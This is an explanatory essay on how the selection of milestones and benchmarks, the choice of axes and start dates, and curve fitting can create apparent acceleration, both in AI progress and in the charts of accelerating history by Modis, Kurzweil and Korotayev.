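# How the choice of milestones and benchmarks can create apparent acceleration in AI progress

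## What does it mean to say that progress is accelerating?

To say that progress is accelerating means that advances in knowledge and technology come faster than they used to, and that their pace is still rising. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and others have made this claim about the whole of human history. Today researchers, investors and governments argue over whether it holds for artificial intelligence (AI). The evidence is nearly always a chart of some measure of achievement over time, with a line that gets steeper. Some choices of what to plot make the line steepen whether or not progress is accelerating.

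### Levels, rates and changes of rate

A level is how much there is of something at one moment, such as a test score of 60%. A rate is how fast the level changes, such as 10 percentage points a year. Acceleration is an increase in the rate, such as a gain of 10 points last year and 15 this year. A new record score shows that the level has risen, but detecting a change in the rate requires at least three dated measurements, and in practice many more, because every measurement has some error.

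"Acceleration" is also ambiguous because people state rates both in units and in per cent. A quantity that goes from 10 to 20 to 40 gains 10 units and then 20, but its percentage growth stays at 100%. Exponential growth therefore counts as acceleration in units but not in per cent. When a quantity has grown exponentially for years, people who say it is accelerating usually make the stricter claim that its doubling time (the time it takes to double) is getting shorter.

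Most of the charts in this debate follow one of four patterns of growth. Here all four start at 10, and *t* is the number of years since the start.

| Growth | Formula | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 + 10*t* | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Exponential | 10 × 2ᵗ | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
| Hyperbolic | 60 / (6 − *t*) | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 | infinite |
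| S-shaped | 100 / (1 + 9 × 2⁻ᵗ) | 10 | 18 | 31 | 47 | 64 | 78 | 88 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year and never reaches infinity at a finite date. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rises (here 20%, 25%, 33%, 50%, 100%), and the formula gives infinity in year 6. The hyperbolic row has the lowest values of the four for most of its course, and it overtakes the exponential row only about five weeks before it reaches infinity. No real quantity can become infinite, so real growth can follow a hyperbolic curve only for a while. S-shaped growth, whose usual formula is the logistic function, levels off toward a ceiling, in this case 100. Its yearly gains rise from 8 to 17 and then fall back to 10, and the curve is steepest at its inflection point. Well below the ceiling, an S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential.

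How these patterns look depends on the axes. On ordinary linear axes, only the linear row makes a straight line. The exponential and hyperbolic rows both bend upwards and are hard to tell apart by eye. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 takes up as much room as the step from 100 to 1,000. A semi-logarithmic chart uses a logarithmic axis for the quantity and an ordinary one for time. On this kind of chart, exponential growth is a straight line, hyperbolic growth still bends upwards, and the other two patterns bend towards the horizontal.

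Both axes of a double-logarithmic chart are logarithmic, so someone has to choose the date from which to count the years. Charts of long-run history, including Kurzweil's best-known one, count backwards from the present. If we count back from year 6 in the table, the hyperbolic row becomes a straight line and the other three flatten out as that date approaches. Saying that progress follows a straight line on this kind of chart is therefore a far stronger claim than saying it does on a semi-logarithmic one, and the line is straight only if the count starts from the right date.

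### Milestones and benchmark scores

Charts of progress mostly use two kinds of data. The older kind is the milestone list, a set of dated events that someone has judged important enough to represent progress, such as writing, printing and the transistor. These events have no obvious size, so to get a curve, a chart maker counts events per century or plots the gaps between neighbouring events, as Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis did, and reads shorter gaps as faster progress. The curve therefore depends on which events are listed. Adding three inventions from the last hundred years would shorten the recent gaps without any change in what actually happened.

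Researchers usually measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adds to this definition that a research community typically chooses the benchmark as its shared way of comparing models. A benchmark serves as a fixed reference only while researchers use it, so a chart that spans many years usually has to switch from one benchmark to another.

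A score of 70% means little without a human baseline, which is how well people do on the same tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving the tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. In practice, baselines are much less rigorous. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated what time limit its human participants had. "Better than humans" on such a benchmark can mean better than a few people of unknown skill who may have had too little time.

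The time people take to do a task can also serve as a unit of measurement. METR, a research non-profit, reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR obtained the human times for its 228 software tasks. Engineers typically made about four timed attempts at a task, and METR averaged the times of the successful ones. For the 29% of tasks without valid timings, it used an expert's estimate. On this measure, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, has a time horizon of about four minutes.

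A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation by two conditions. The differences between the top models must be small enough to be noise, and their scores must be close to the highest that the benchmark allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation, since the models may all be equally bad at the task. Reaching the human baseline does not by itself mean that a benchmark is saturated, because two models can both beat the baseline and still differ clearly from each other.

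By the index of Akhtar and colleagues, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks were highly saturated, but that number depends on how they estimate the noise in a score. They treat a test of *n* questions as though it had only √*n*, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 88%. Under their rule the gap is less than half a standard error, and the test counts as highly saturated. If all 10,000 questions are used, the same gap is about four and a half standard errors, and the test easily separates the models. When Akhtar and colleagues tried using the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The index is therefore fairly reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation, but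 less reliable for counting how many are saturated.

This happens so often because each benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, a benchmark can distinguish between models only if it is neither far too hard nor far too easy for them. Suppose a model's underlying ability grows by the same step every year, and each step doubles its odds of answering correctly. If it starts at 10%, its scores will match the S-shaped row in the table above. The chart will seem to show progress speeding up until about year 4 and then slowing down, even though ability has grown at a constant pace. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) examined 3,765 benchmarks and found that many moved quickly towards saturation and that gains tended to arrive in bursts.

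### The choices behind a progress chart

Anyone who plots AI progress over time must first choose which milestones or benchmarks to include, the start date, which models to plot, the units, and the function to fit, and none of these choices has a neutral default.

Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating can depend on the benchmark, and there are many to choose from. Akhtar and colleagues counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested four measures of capability for acceleration. It found strong evidence on three, which lean heavily towards programming and mathematics. On the fourth, built from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a straight line fitted best, so that test alone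 would have suggested steady progress.

The start date matters as much. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series, which begins with models from 2019, and about 131 days from 2023 onward. These rates correspond to yearly growth by factors of 3.6 and nearly 7. Both figures are correct, and the gap between them may reflect real acceleration, but a reader who sees only one can't tell whether the rate has changed.

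The choice of which models to plot can also make progress appear to accelerate. Most charts include only models that scored higher than every earlier model when they came out (called "state of the art", or SOTA, on release). This excludes many small, cheap models that weren't built to break records, but it also ties the curve to companies' release schedules. If a company switches from yearly to monthly releases, the public record no longer trails its best work by up to a year, and the catching up can look like faster progress. To guard against this, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways: record-setting models only, the main numbered releases of three large companies, the best score available on each day, and a version of the daily series that fills the time between records with a gradual rise. Its main conclusions were the same in all four.

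Whether a trend is called linear or exponential depends on the units. Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's time horizons before fitting trends, so its "linear" trend is the one METR calls exponential, and its "exponential" trend is an exponential of an exponential. A harder problem is that a one-unit step may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the axis. A degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature anywhere on the scale, but a time horizon, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, is a statistical estimate and not a direct physical measurement.

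The last choice is which function to fit to the data. Epoch AI fitted eight to each series: a straight line, two kinds of broken line, and five curves that bend upwards, the most extreme being a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It judged them by how well they predicted later data left out of the fit. On any single measure, several of the faster-than-linear fits did about equally well, so the growth rate remained uncertain.

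*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the 15 record-setting models in METR's data, where METR had fitted an exponential. The S-curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, before the paper was written, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. The S-curve also had a much smaller average error than METR's exponential, but the comparison is uneven, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They minimised errors in the time horizon itself, so the few longest horizons dominate the fit, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm, which gives every doubling the same weight. Nine months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research. Ge and colleagues were still right that the data they had were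 not enough to choose between the two curves.

Two checks help show whether a curve describes the world or the choices made in constructing it. The first is whether the shape would survive if other competent people had made those choices differently. The second is whether the same choices would have produced the same shape if progress had been steady. METR's trend does reasonably well on the second check, at least in one respect. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the models' release dates are used only to plot the time horizons, not to estimate them, so nothing in the estimation forces the points into an exponential. Milestone lists have more trouble with this check because the person who picks the events knows their dates.

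A chart that fails these checks is weak evidence of either acceleration or steady progress, because progress may have sped up even if the milestones were badly chosen. Settling the question requires other evidence. Selection can also make progress look slower than it was. If a historian lists events only after fifty years have confirmed their importance, the list will thin out towards the present. Benchmarks near saturation have the same effect, because a large gain in ability can add only a point or two to a score of 97%. METR had a similar problem in January 2026, when its task set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, and it began building harder ones.

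## Where do the charts of accelerating history come from?

Most of the data behind the best-known charts of accelerating history come from Modis, who wanted to know whether change would keep speeding up. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) dated the major turning points of the past 15 billion years, from the big bang to the internet. Three years later, Kurzweil plotted these dates, along with a list of his own, in *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil predicted a "Singularity" around 2045, a period of technological change so fast that it permanently changes human life, while Modis drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same dates.

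### How Modis made his list

Modis began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. An S-curve fitted them, but critics objected that the choice of milestones could be biased, so he looked for other people's lists. He ended up with 13 lists containing 302 dates. The longest, with 47 events, was the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar. Others came from the American Museum of Natural History, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. Many covered only their authors' subject, such as the early universe or human evolution.

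The lists often disagreed about dates, putting the big bang anywhere from 13 to 20 billion years ago and the mastery of fire anywhere from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago. To combine them, Modis sorted all the dates into time buckets. After trying various sizes, he chose buckets that widen logarithmically into the past, sized so that each contained a single cluster of dates. He used the peak of each cluster as the date of one "canonical" milestone, which produced 28 milestones. That number depends partly on the bucket widths, and having one milestone per bucket makes the gaps longer in the deep past because older buckets are wider.

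Modis wrote the thirteenth list himself. He thought his research had put him in a good position to do so, and he needed data on the twentieth century, which the other authors had neglected. The two latest canonical milestones rest on his list alone. One combines DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, and the other the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He normally estimated the error in a milestone's date from the spread between authors, but these two had only one author, so he arbitrarily gave them the average error of the rest. The end of the curve, which matters most for any claim about acceleration today, therefore had no independent check.

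According to Modis, only Sagan's list among the other twelve reached the twentieth century, and its format had shaped its dates. Sagan fit the history of the universe into one calendar year, in which a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. Between 570 million and 41 million years ago, his events come roughly 41 million years apart, one for each day in the second half of December. From 4,800 years ago to the present, they come 400 to 500 years apart, about one per second. Taken literally, these recent entries would mean that history has not sped up since the early dynasties of Egypt. Modis suspected that Sagan had gone through the calendar one slot at a time and reported an event for each.

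### From dates to "complexity"

Modis wanted to measure how much complexity each milestone had added to the world, but there is no accepted way to measure complexity. He therefore defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all 28 milestones are equally important, arguing that a list of only the greatest events will contain events of roughly similar weight. With importance fixed, the definition turns into a formula:

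complexity added = importance ÷ years until the next milestone

*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) reprints Modis's dates. If importance is set to 1, the latest milestones have the following scores.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 0.00016 |
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 0.00040 |
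| Democracy, city-states | 2,437 | 997 | 0.0010 |
| Zero and decimals | 1,440 | 901 | 0.0011 |
| Printing, scientific method | 539 | 314 | 0.0032 |
| Steam engine, political revolutions | 225 | 125 | 0.0080 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 | 0.020 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 0.022 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | – | – |

The last column is 1 divided by the gap, not a measurement of complexity. The steam engine's score therefore depends only on its own date and the date of the next entry, which in turn depends on how finely the author divides events. If Modis had given the personal computer its own entry, in 1976 for example, the 45-year gap would have become gaps of 26 and 19 years, with scores of 0.038 and 0.053. The levelling-off at the bottom of the table would have disappeared.

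That levelling-off mattered for his forecast. Modis fitted two curves to the scores, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic. The bell-shaped curve fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%, and it put the fastest change in history around 1990. These percentages come from a chi-square test, which normally rejects a curve only below about 5%, so the test ruled out neither curve. Modis also argued from common sense against the exponential, on which all the remaining milestones in history would arrive within 26 years. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he pointed out that 2025 alone would then have more milestones than the whole twentieth century. The exponential also predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which he had seen when he wrote an update to his 2002 paper.

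The date of the peak depends on the list. When Modis applied his method to 13 events chosen by another writer, Richard Coren, the peak moved from 1990 to about 1860. He called this exceptionally good agreement for such a short list, but attributed it partly to luck. Modis (2006) was more cautious in *The Singularity Myth*, writing that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously".

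Modis (2026) nevertheless applies the same formula to 14 milestones, from fire to AI, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*. He acknowledges the "inherent subjectivity in choosing milestones" and tries to offset it by checking his choices with Nobel laureates and other reputable sources. Even so, his date for the domestication of fire has moved from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago, and it now comes before *Homo sapiens* instead of after. The fitted peak has also moved, from around 1990 to the early twenty-first century, so it is still close to the time of writing.

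### Kurzweil's countdown

Kurzweil's claim that history accelerates predates Modis's first publication on the subject in 2002. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) said that the rate of "paradigm shifts", meaning fundamental changes in how things are done, doubles about every decade. The famous charts appear in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*.

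The first chart, "Countdown to Singularity", uses Kurzweil's own list of about twenty events, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows the time since each event, and the vertical axis shows the time from that event to the next. Both axes are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, which runs from a gap of two billion years after the origin of life to a gap of 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

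A second version plots the same points on the same vertical axis, but with a linear time axis. The chart spans four billion years, so all human activity falls in a sliver at the right-hand edge, where the points drop almost vertically. Kurzweil says this version shows the acceleration "more dramatically".

Two more charts use the lists that Modis gathered. One overlays fifteen of the lists, and the other plots the canonical milestones. Kurzweil's vertical axis shows the gap between events, and Modis's complexity score is 1 divided by that gap, so both plotted the same information. Kurzweil took this as evidence that order and complexity grow exponentially, and he expected the growth to continue.

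### Panov's list and Korotayev's hyperbola

In Moscow, the physicist Alexander Panov had meanwhile compiled a similar list, which he first presented in 2003. His 20 "biospheric revolutions" begin with the origin of life and end with the information revolution of 1950 and the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He plotted the number of revolutions per year, which is again 1 divided by the gap between revolutions. Each gap was on average 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Gaps that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total, so the sequence must end on a definite date, which Panov calculated to be 2004.

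Korotayev, who works on mathematical models of history, fitted the same type of curve to both lists. For the dates that Kurzweil had taken from Modis he obtained

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where *t* is the calendar year and *y* is the number of milestones per year. Panov's list gave 1.886 in place of 2.054 and 2027 in place of 2029. In both cases R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was 0.999. In 1829 the curve gives about one milestone per century, and in the year 29 about one per thousand years.

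Kurzweil called this pattern exponential, but Korotayev calls it hyperbolic because the rate's doubling time keeps shrinking instead of staying constant. The rate doubles each time the number of years left until 2029 halves, so it doubled between the years 29 and 1029, again by 1529, and again by 1779. An exponential rate that doubled every decade would have risen about a thousandfold over the twentieth century, but on Korotayev's curve the rate rose less than fivefold. Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil explained mathematical singularities with a graph of *y* = 1/*x* a few pages after the countdown charts and did not notice that it was the same curve.

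Modis also used the word "exponential", but correctly, because his horizontal axis shows the number of the milestone (first, second, third) and not the date. On his exponential, each gap is 47% as long as the one before. If the next gap is *g* years, all the remaining gaps add up to *g* × (1 + 0.47 + 0.47² + …), or *g*/0.53. The rate, 1/*g*, is therefore always about 1.9 divided by the years remaining. So the curve that Modis rejected in 2002 is almost the same, when plotted in calendar time, as the hyperbola that Korotayev published in 2018.

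An R² of 0.999 is less impressive here than it looks, because the rates in Modis's list differ by a factor of more than 100 million. Across that range, a curve that follows the broad trend will have an R² close to 1 even if it misses individual gaps by a wide margin. The formula predicts a gap of about 102 million years between the first mammals and the next milestone, but the gap in Modis's list is 71 million. For the gap after the first stone tools, the formula predicts 1.1 million years and the list has 1.6 million. The end date is also uncertain. Panov calculated 2004 from his own list, while Korotayev calculated 2027 from the same list.

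Korotayev thinks the end date of a curve like this, here 2029, is roughly when the pattern has to break down. He doesn't expect anything to become infinite then. He compares the curve to one that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted in 1960 to world population. Their hyperbola matched the years from 1 to 1958 very well and reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but population growth left that curve in the early 1970s and then slowed. Korotayev thinks the pace of global change has likewise been slowing for decades.

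He also offers a reason why milestones and population might follow the same curve. More people means more inventors, whose technology lets the population grow further, which brings the next breakthrough sooner. On this account, slower population growth should slow the milestones too. The mechanism is plausible for the human part of the curve, but it can't explain the billions of years before there were inventors. Neither list has an entry later than 1995, so the milestones can't confirm a slowdown, and Korotayev has to rely on data about population, economic growth and technology.

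### Did the authors pick the points to fit the curve?

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised this objection before Modis's paper or Kurzweil's book appeared, after seeing Kurzweil present his charts at an event in Atlanta. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curves he wanted to find. To show how easily this could be done, he gave two forecasts that he didn't believe but that rested on the same kind of extrapolation as Kurzweil's. Someone who starts with Sputnik and goes on to Apollo, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the 1990s can "prove" that space exploration is winding down. A list of struggles for rights, from 1776 through the American Civil War and women's suffrage to gay rights and animal rights, speeds up towards a moral singularity in about 1969.

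Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that the more points he added, the clearer the exponential trends became. He asked whether Lanier really thought any calculating device from 1901 could match the price-performance of a machine from 2001. This is a good answer for computers, because calculations per second per dollar can be measured for any machine, including one that a critic picks, and no choice of machines will make those of 1901 look as good as those of 2001. But nobody can measure the Cambrian explosion and the World Wide Web on a common scale, and a critic who adds events to a milestone list changes the gaps that the chart displays. On the history of life, Kurzweil only repeats the sequence, from body plans that took tens of millions of years to a Web that took a few years.

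Kurzweil gave a better answer four years later, with the chart of fifteen lists. He wrote that the straight line "does not depend on my particular selection of events", because lists by many other people show the same trend with some added noise. If fifteen authors had compiled their lists independently, that would be strong evidence that he had not picked events to fit the trend.

The fifteen lists behind Kurzweil's chart in *The Singularity Is Near* were not independent, as Modis complained in his review of the book. One was Modis's own, which drew heavily on twelve others he had collected. Another was the average of thirteen lists already on the chart. Boyer had supplied his milestones without dates, so Modis added them. One list came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Of the outside sources, only Sagan's covered the whole span from the big bang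 to the present with its own dates. Far fewer than fifteen lists therefore cover most periods, and the detail for the late twentieth century comes from Modis.

Panov's list is a much better test. Korotayev confirmed with Panov and Modis that neither had known of the other's work, and he found that the original versions of their lists shared no sources. Panov had relied mainly on Russian scholarship, while Modis had used only works in English. The lists differ in length, and only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date in both. Korotayev had "serious doubts" about how the milestones had been chosen and dated, and he began to take the lists seriously only when they produced nearly the same equation despite their differences. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) again finds a hyperbola, but it adds less evidence because it uses the same two lists.

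The match between Panov's and Modis's lists makes it unlikely that either man chose events to suit his own theory, especially as neither had tried to fit this equation. But the lists could match because the two men shared a habit of selection. Both were looking back from about 2000, with far more detailed records of recent centuries than of the Palaeolithic. If people generally pick events at intervals that lengthen in proportion to their distance from the present, separately compiled lists will give the same curve whether or not history has accelerated.

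## Can a list of events show acceleration when there was none?

Yes, if whoever compiles the list picks events more densely from the recent past than from the distant past, which is common. Suppose one equally important event had happened every year for the past million years, so that progress was steady. A historian with room for about twenty events picks one from a million years ago, one from 500,000 years ago and one from 250,000 years ago, and keeps halving the age until she reaches last year, which takes 21 events. The first gap on her list is half a million years and the last is one year, so history seems to have sped up by a factor of about 500,000, even though every event is real and correctly dated.

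### Even spacing on a logarithmic timeline

A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), argued that spacing events evenly along a logarithmic timeline is enough to produce the charts of Modis and Kurzweil. It assumes a list maker who wants to cover a very long period but also include recent events, so that readers can relate to the list. On an ordinary timeline one metre long and covering four billion years, everything since the invention of writing would fit into about a thousandth of a millimetre. So the list maker uses a logarithmic timeline, with equal distances between the marks for 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago, and spaces the events evenly along it.

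The rest is algebra. Let *a* be an event's age, in years before the present. Even spacing on a logarithmic timeline means that each event is *k* times as old as the next one, so the next event has age *a*/*k*, and

gap = *a* − *a*/*k* = *a* × (1 − 1/*k*)

Every gap is therefore the same share of the event's age. If *k* is 2, the share is half, and if *k* is 10, it is 90%. Call this share *s*. On Kurzweil's double-logarithmic chart of "time to next event" against "time before present", the points lie on a straight line, because

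log(gap) = log(*a*) + log(*s*)

The number of events per year is 1 divided by the gap. If the author writes in year *T* and the event happened in year *t*, its age is *T* − *t*, which gives

events per year = (1/*s*) / (*T* − *t*)

This is a hyperbola of the kind that Korotayev fitted to the lists of Modis and Panov, and it goes to infinity in the year the author made the list. The derivation requires no assumptions about technology, complexity or how fast events actually happened.

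People might space events this way because they take less interest in older events. The post suggests that someone living in 1600 would have listed as many momentous events for the previous century as we would for the twentieth. Someone making a list today reduces the sixteenth century to "the Reformation", but lists radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors, the internet and the human genome for the twentieth.

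The post tested the idea by fitting a straight line to the gaps in Modis's data, plotted against the ages of the events on linear axes. The R² was 0.7, which the post described as surprisingly good for such rough data. But this is a weak test, because on these axes a few events from billions of years ago determine the line, while all of human history sits in one corner. Dividing each gap by the age of the event that opens it is more informative.

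### The gaps in Modis's lists

Here is that calculation for the 14 milestones that Modis used in 2026.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 700,000 | 400,000 | 0.57 |
| *Homo sapiens*, language | 300,000 | 200,000 | 0.67 |
| Burial of the dead | 100,000 | 60,000 | 0.60 |
| Rock art | 40,000 | 29,930 | 0.75 |
| Agriculture, first cities | 10,070 | 4,620 | 0.46 |
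| Wheel, writing | 5,450 | 2,914 | 0.53 |
| Democracy, city-states | 2,536 | 1,121 | 0.44 |
| Zero and decimals | 1,415 | 928 | 0.66 |
| Renaissance, printing | 487 | 287 | 0.59 |
| Industrial revolution | 200 | 103 | 0.52 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 97 | 46 | 0.47 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 51 | 46 | 0.90 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | 28 | 5.60 |
| AI, social media | −23 | – | – |

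From fire to modern physics, the gap shrinks from 400,000 years to 46, a factor of nearly 9,000, but it stays between 0.44 and 0.75 of the event's age. The later rows break this pattern mainly because Modis counts from 2000, although his list runs to 2023. If we count from 2026, when he published the list, the shares for the transistor and the internet fall to 0.60 and 0.90, and all thirteen gaps lie between 0.37 and 0.90 of the event's age, close to what the historian with the halving rule would produce.

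The longer list that Kurzweil took from Modis is even more regular. Korotayev reprints 27 of its dates, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. In 25 of the 26 gaps, the time to the next event is between 0.34 and 0.75 of the earlier event's age. If the events were placed at random on a logarithmic timeline, only about four gaps in ten would fall in that range. Real turning points should be spaced at least somewhat irregularly, so the regularity probably comes from the widening time buckets that Modis used to combine his sources. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) used the same method to reduce 128 milestones to the 14 in the table. One cluster, around 1900, contained 19 of the 128.

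Modis has considered whether the acceleration is an illusion. We remember fewer events the further back we look, and he wrote in 2012 that this alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". He describes a woman telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and wonders whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone will in a thousand years.

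He now has three answers. First, the greatest milestones should stay important however much time passes. Second, his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, which is too recent for people to have forgotten a milestone that important. Third, he thinks recent decades are unlikely to contain a great milestone that nobody has noticed, because people recognised most great milestones at once.

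These answers deal with forgetting, but a list maker can remember everything and still space events logarithmically by merging old events and splitting recent ones. Modis's list combines the Renaissance, the printing press and the scientific method into one entry, but counts the internet and AI separately, though they are only 28 years apart. The gaps between the six recent milestones are also roughly proportional to their ages, so they have the same problem. In recent decades, the danger is that the list includes events later generations will consider minor, rather than that it leaves out milestones nobody has noticed yet.

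### Why the singularity is always close to the author

The gaps on an evenly spaced logarithmic list shrink by a constant factor, so they add up to a finite time, as Panov's do. With the halving rule, the gaps after an event 1,600 years ago are 800, 400, 200 years and so on, which add up to 1,600 years. With any other ratio, the gaps after an event also add up to its age, so the end date that looks like a prediction is always the date from which the author counted.

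Real lists are less regular, so their end dates scatter around the author's lifetime. In the table above, each gap from fire to modern physics is on average about 40% as long as the one before. If the gaps had kept shrinking at about that rate after the 46 years following modern physics, to 19, 7 and 3 years and so on, all the remaining milestones would have arrived by about 1980.

Suppose that authors in 1500, 1900 and 2000 all follow the halving rule. The table gives the dates of the events they would choose.

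| Age of the event when the author writes | Author in 1500 | Author in 1900 | Author in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 years | 700 | 1100 | 1200 |
| 400 years | 1100 | 1500 | 1600 |
| 200 years | 1300 | 1700 | 1800 |
| 100 years | 1400 | 1800 | 1900 |
| 50 years | 1450 | 1850 | 1950 |
| 25 years | 1475 | 1875 | 1975 |
| Year in which the curve becomes infinite | 1500 | 1900 | 2000 |

An author writing in 1900 lists three events from the nineteenth century, but an author writing in 2000 lists only one of those events, from 1800. Each author finds the same hyperbola and concludes that it is about to reach infinity.

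The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made this argument against a list of his own. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (Schmidhuber, 2006) divides human history into intervals that halve each time and converge on 2040. It places agriculture 128 lifetimes of 80 years before that date, writing 64, ancient Greece 32, and so on down to the personal computer and the World Wide Web at half a lifetime. It allows each date an error of a little over 10%. Windows of 10% either way cover about 29% of a logarithmic timeline with halving steps. With ten candidate events scattered at random in each interval, at least one would fit about 97% of the time.

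Schmidhuber advised readers to be skeptical of the list. He was born in 1963 and hoped to see the convergence himself, which might have led him to notice the patterns that suited him. He also imagined a historian in 1525 looking back on the printing press in about 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, history would converge in about 1540. Schmidhuber suggested that individuals and societies may give equal memory to intervals that double in length the further back they go. On this view, the period from four to eight lifetimes ago gets about as much space in history books as the period from two to four.

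The American historian Henry Adams predicted a climax of history close to his own time. In an essay dated 1 January 1909, which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he divided the history of thought into phases, each lasting the square root of the previous phase's length in years. A religious phase of 90,000 years gave way to a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would then last about 17.5 years and an "ethereal" one about four, bringing thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921", only twelve years after the essay's date. Adams added that if the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years, the end would come in about 2025. His rule differs from the halving rule, and strictly speaking it has no end, because repeated square roots approach one year, not zero. Still, his forecast shows that a thoughtful person could see history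 as accelerating toward a climax long before computers existed.

Old lists could help distinguish real acceleration from the effects of selection. If milestones follow Korotayev's curve, with its end in 2029, a well-informed author in 1900 should have found recent gaps of about 63 years, and one in 1500 gaps of about 260 years. On a double-logarithmic chart counted back from the author's own time, the points would have levelled off at those values. If selection creates the curve, the gaps would have kept shrinking to a few years, as in the table. Shortening a modern list doesn't provide the same test, because a modern author chose its events. If we remove everything after 1800 from Modis's 14 milestones, extrapolating the remaining gaps still gives an end in about 1995. Adams's forecast is what we would expect from selection, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single author who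 had a strong theory.

### Can the line be extended to today?

Soon after *The Singularity Is Near* came out, the blogger Kevin Drum complained in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) that the book's countdown chart stopped about 30 years before the present. Drum already agreed with Kurzweil that computers would match human intelligence. But when he extended the chart's line to the previous month, it implied that inventions that change the course of history should now be arriving about a week apart.

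This result follows because, on a straight line of this kind, the gap between events is a fixed share of the time before the present, so events a few weeks ago must be only days or weeks apart. No list could include such events, because nobody can yet know which of last month's inventions will rank with agriculture and the telephone. The chart looked plausible partly because it stopped before the line reached the last few weeks.

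Kurzweil replied by email, and Washington Monthly added his reply to the post. He said that extending a double-logarithmic plot isn't valid, and that this one was only meant to show that change had accelerated in the past. He thought a trend could be extended if it is a straight line on a semi-logarithmic chart and someone has checked that the growth won't run into a limit.

The writer Kevin Kelly took the objection further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800, and that the same would have happened when cities first appeared or when radio was invented. (Franklin died in 1790, but the argument doesn't depend on who drew the chart.) Kelly called the singularity "a phantom" that appears whenever someone looks back on exponential growth. He also used a series of charts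 by Philip Winston to show that an exponential on ordinary axes always seems to become vertical at its right-hand edge. If the chart is extended by ten years and rescaled, the part that looked vertical now looks flat, and a new part looks vertical.

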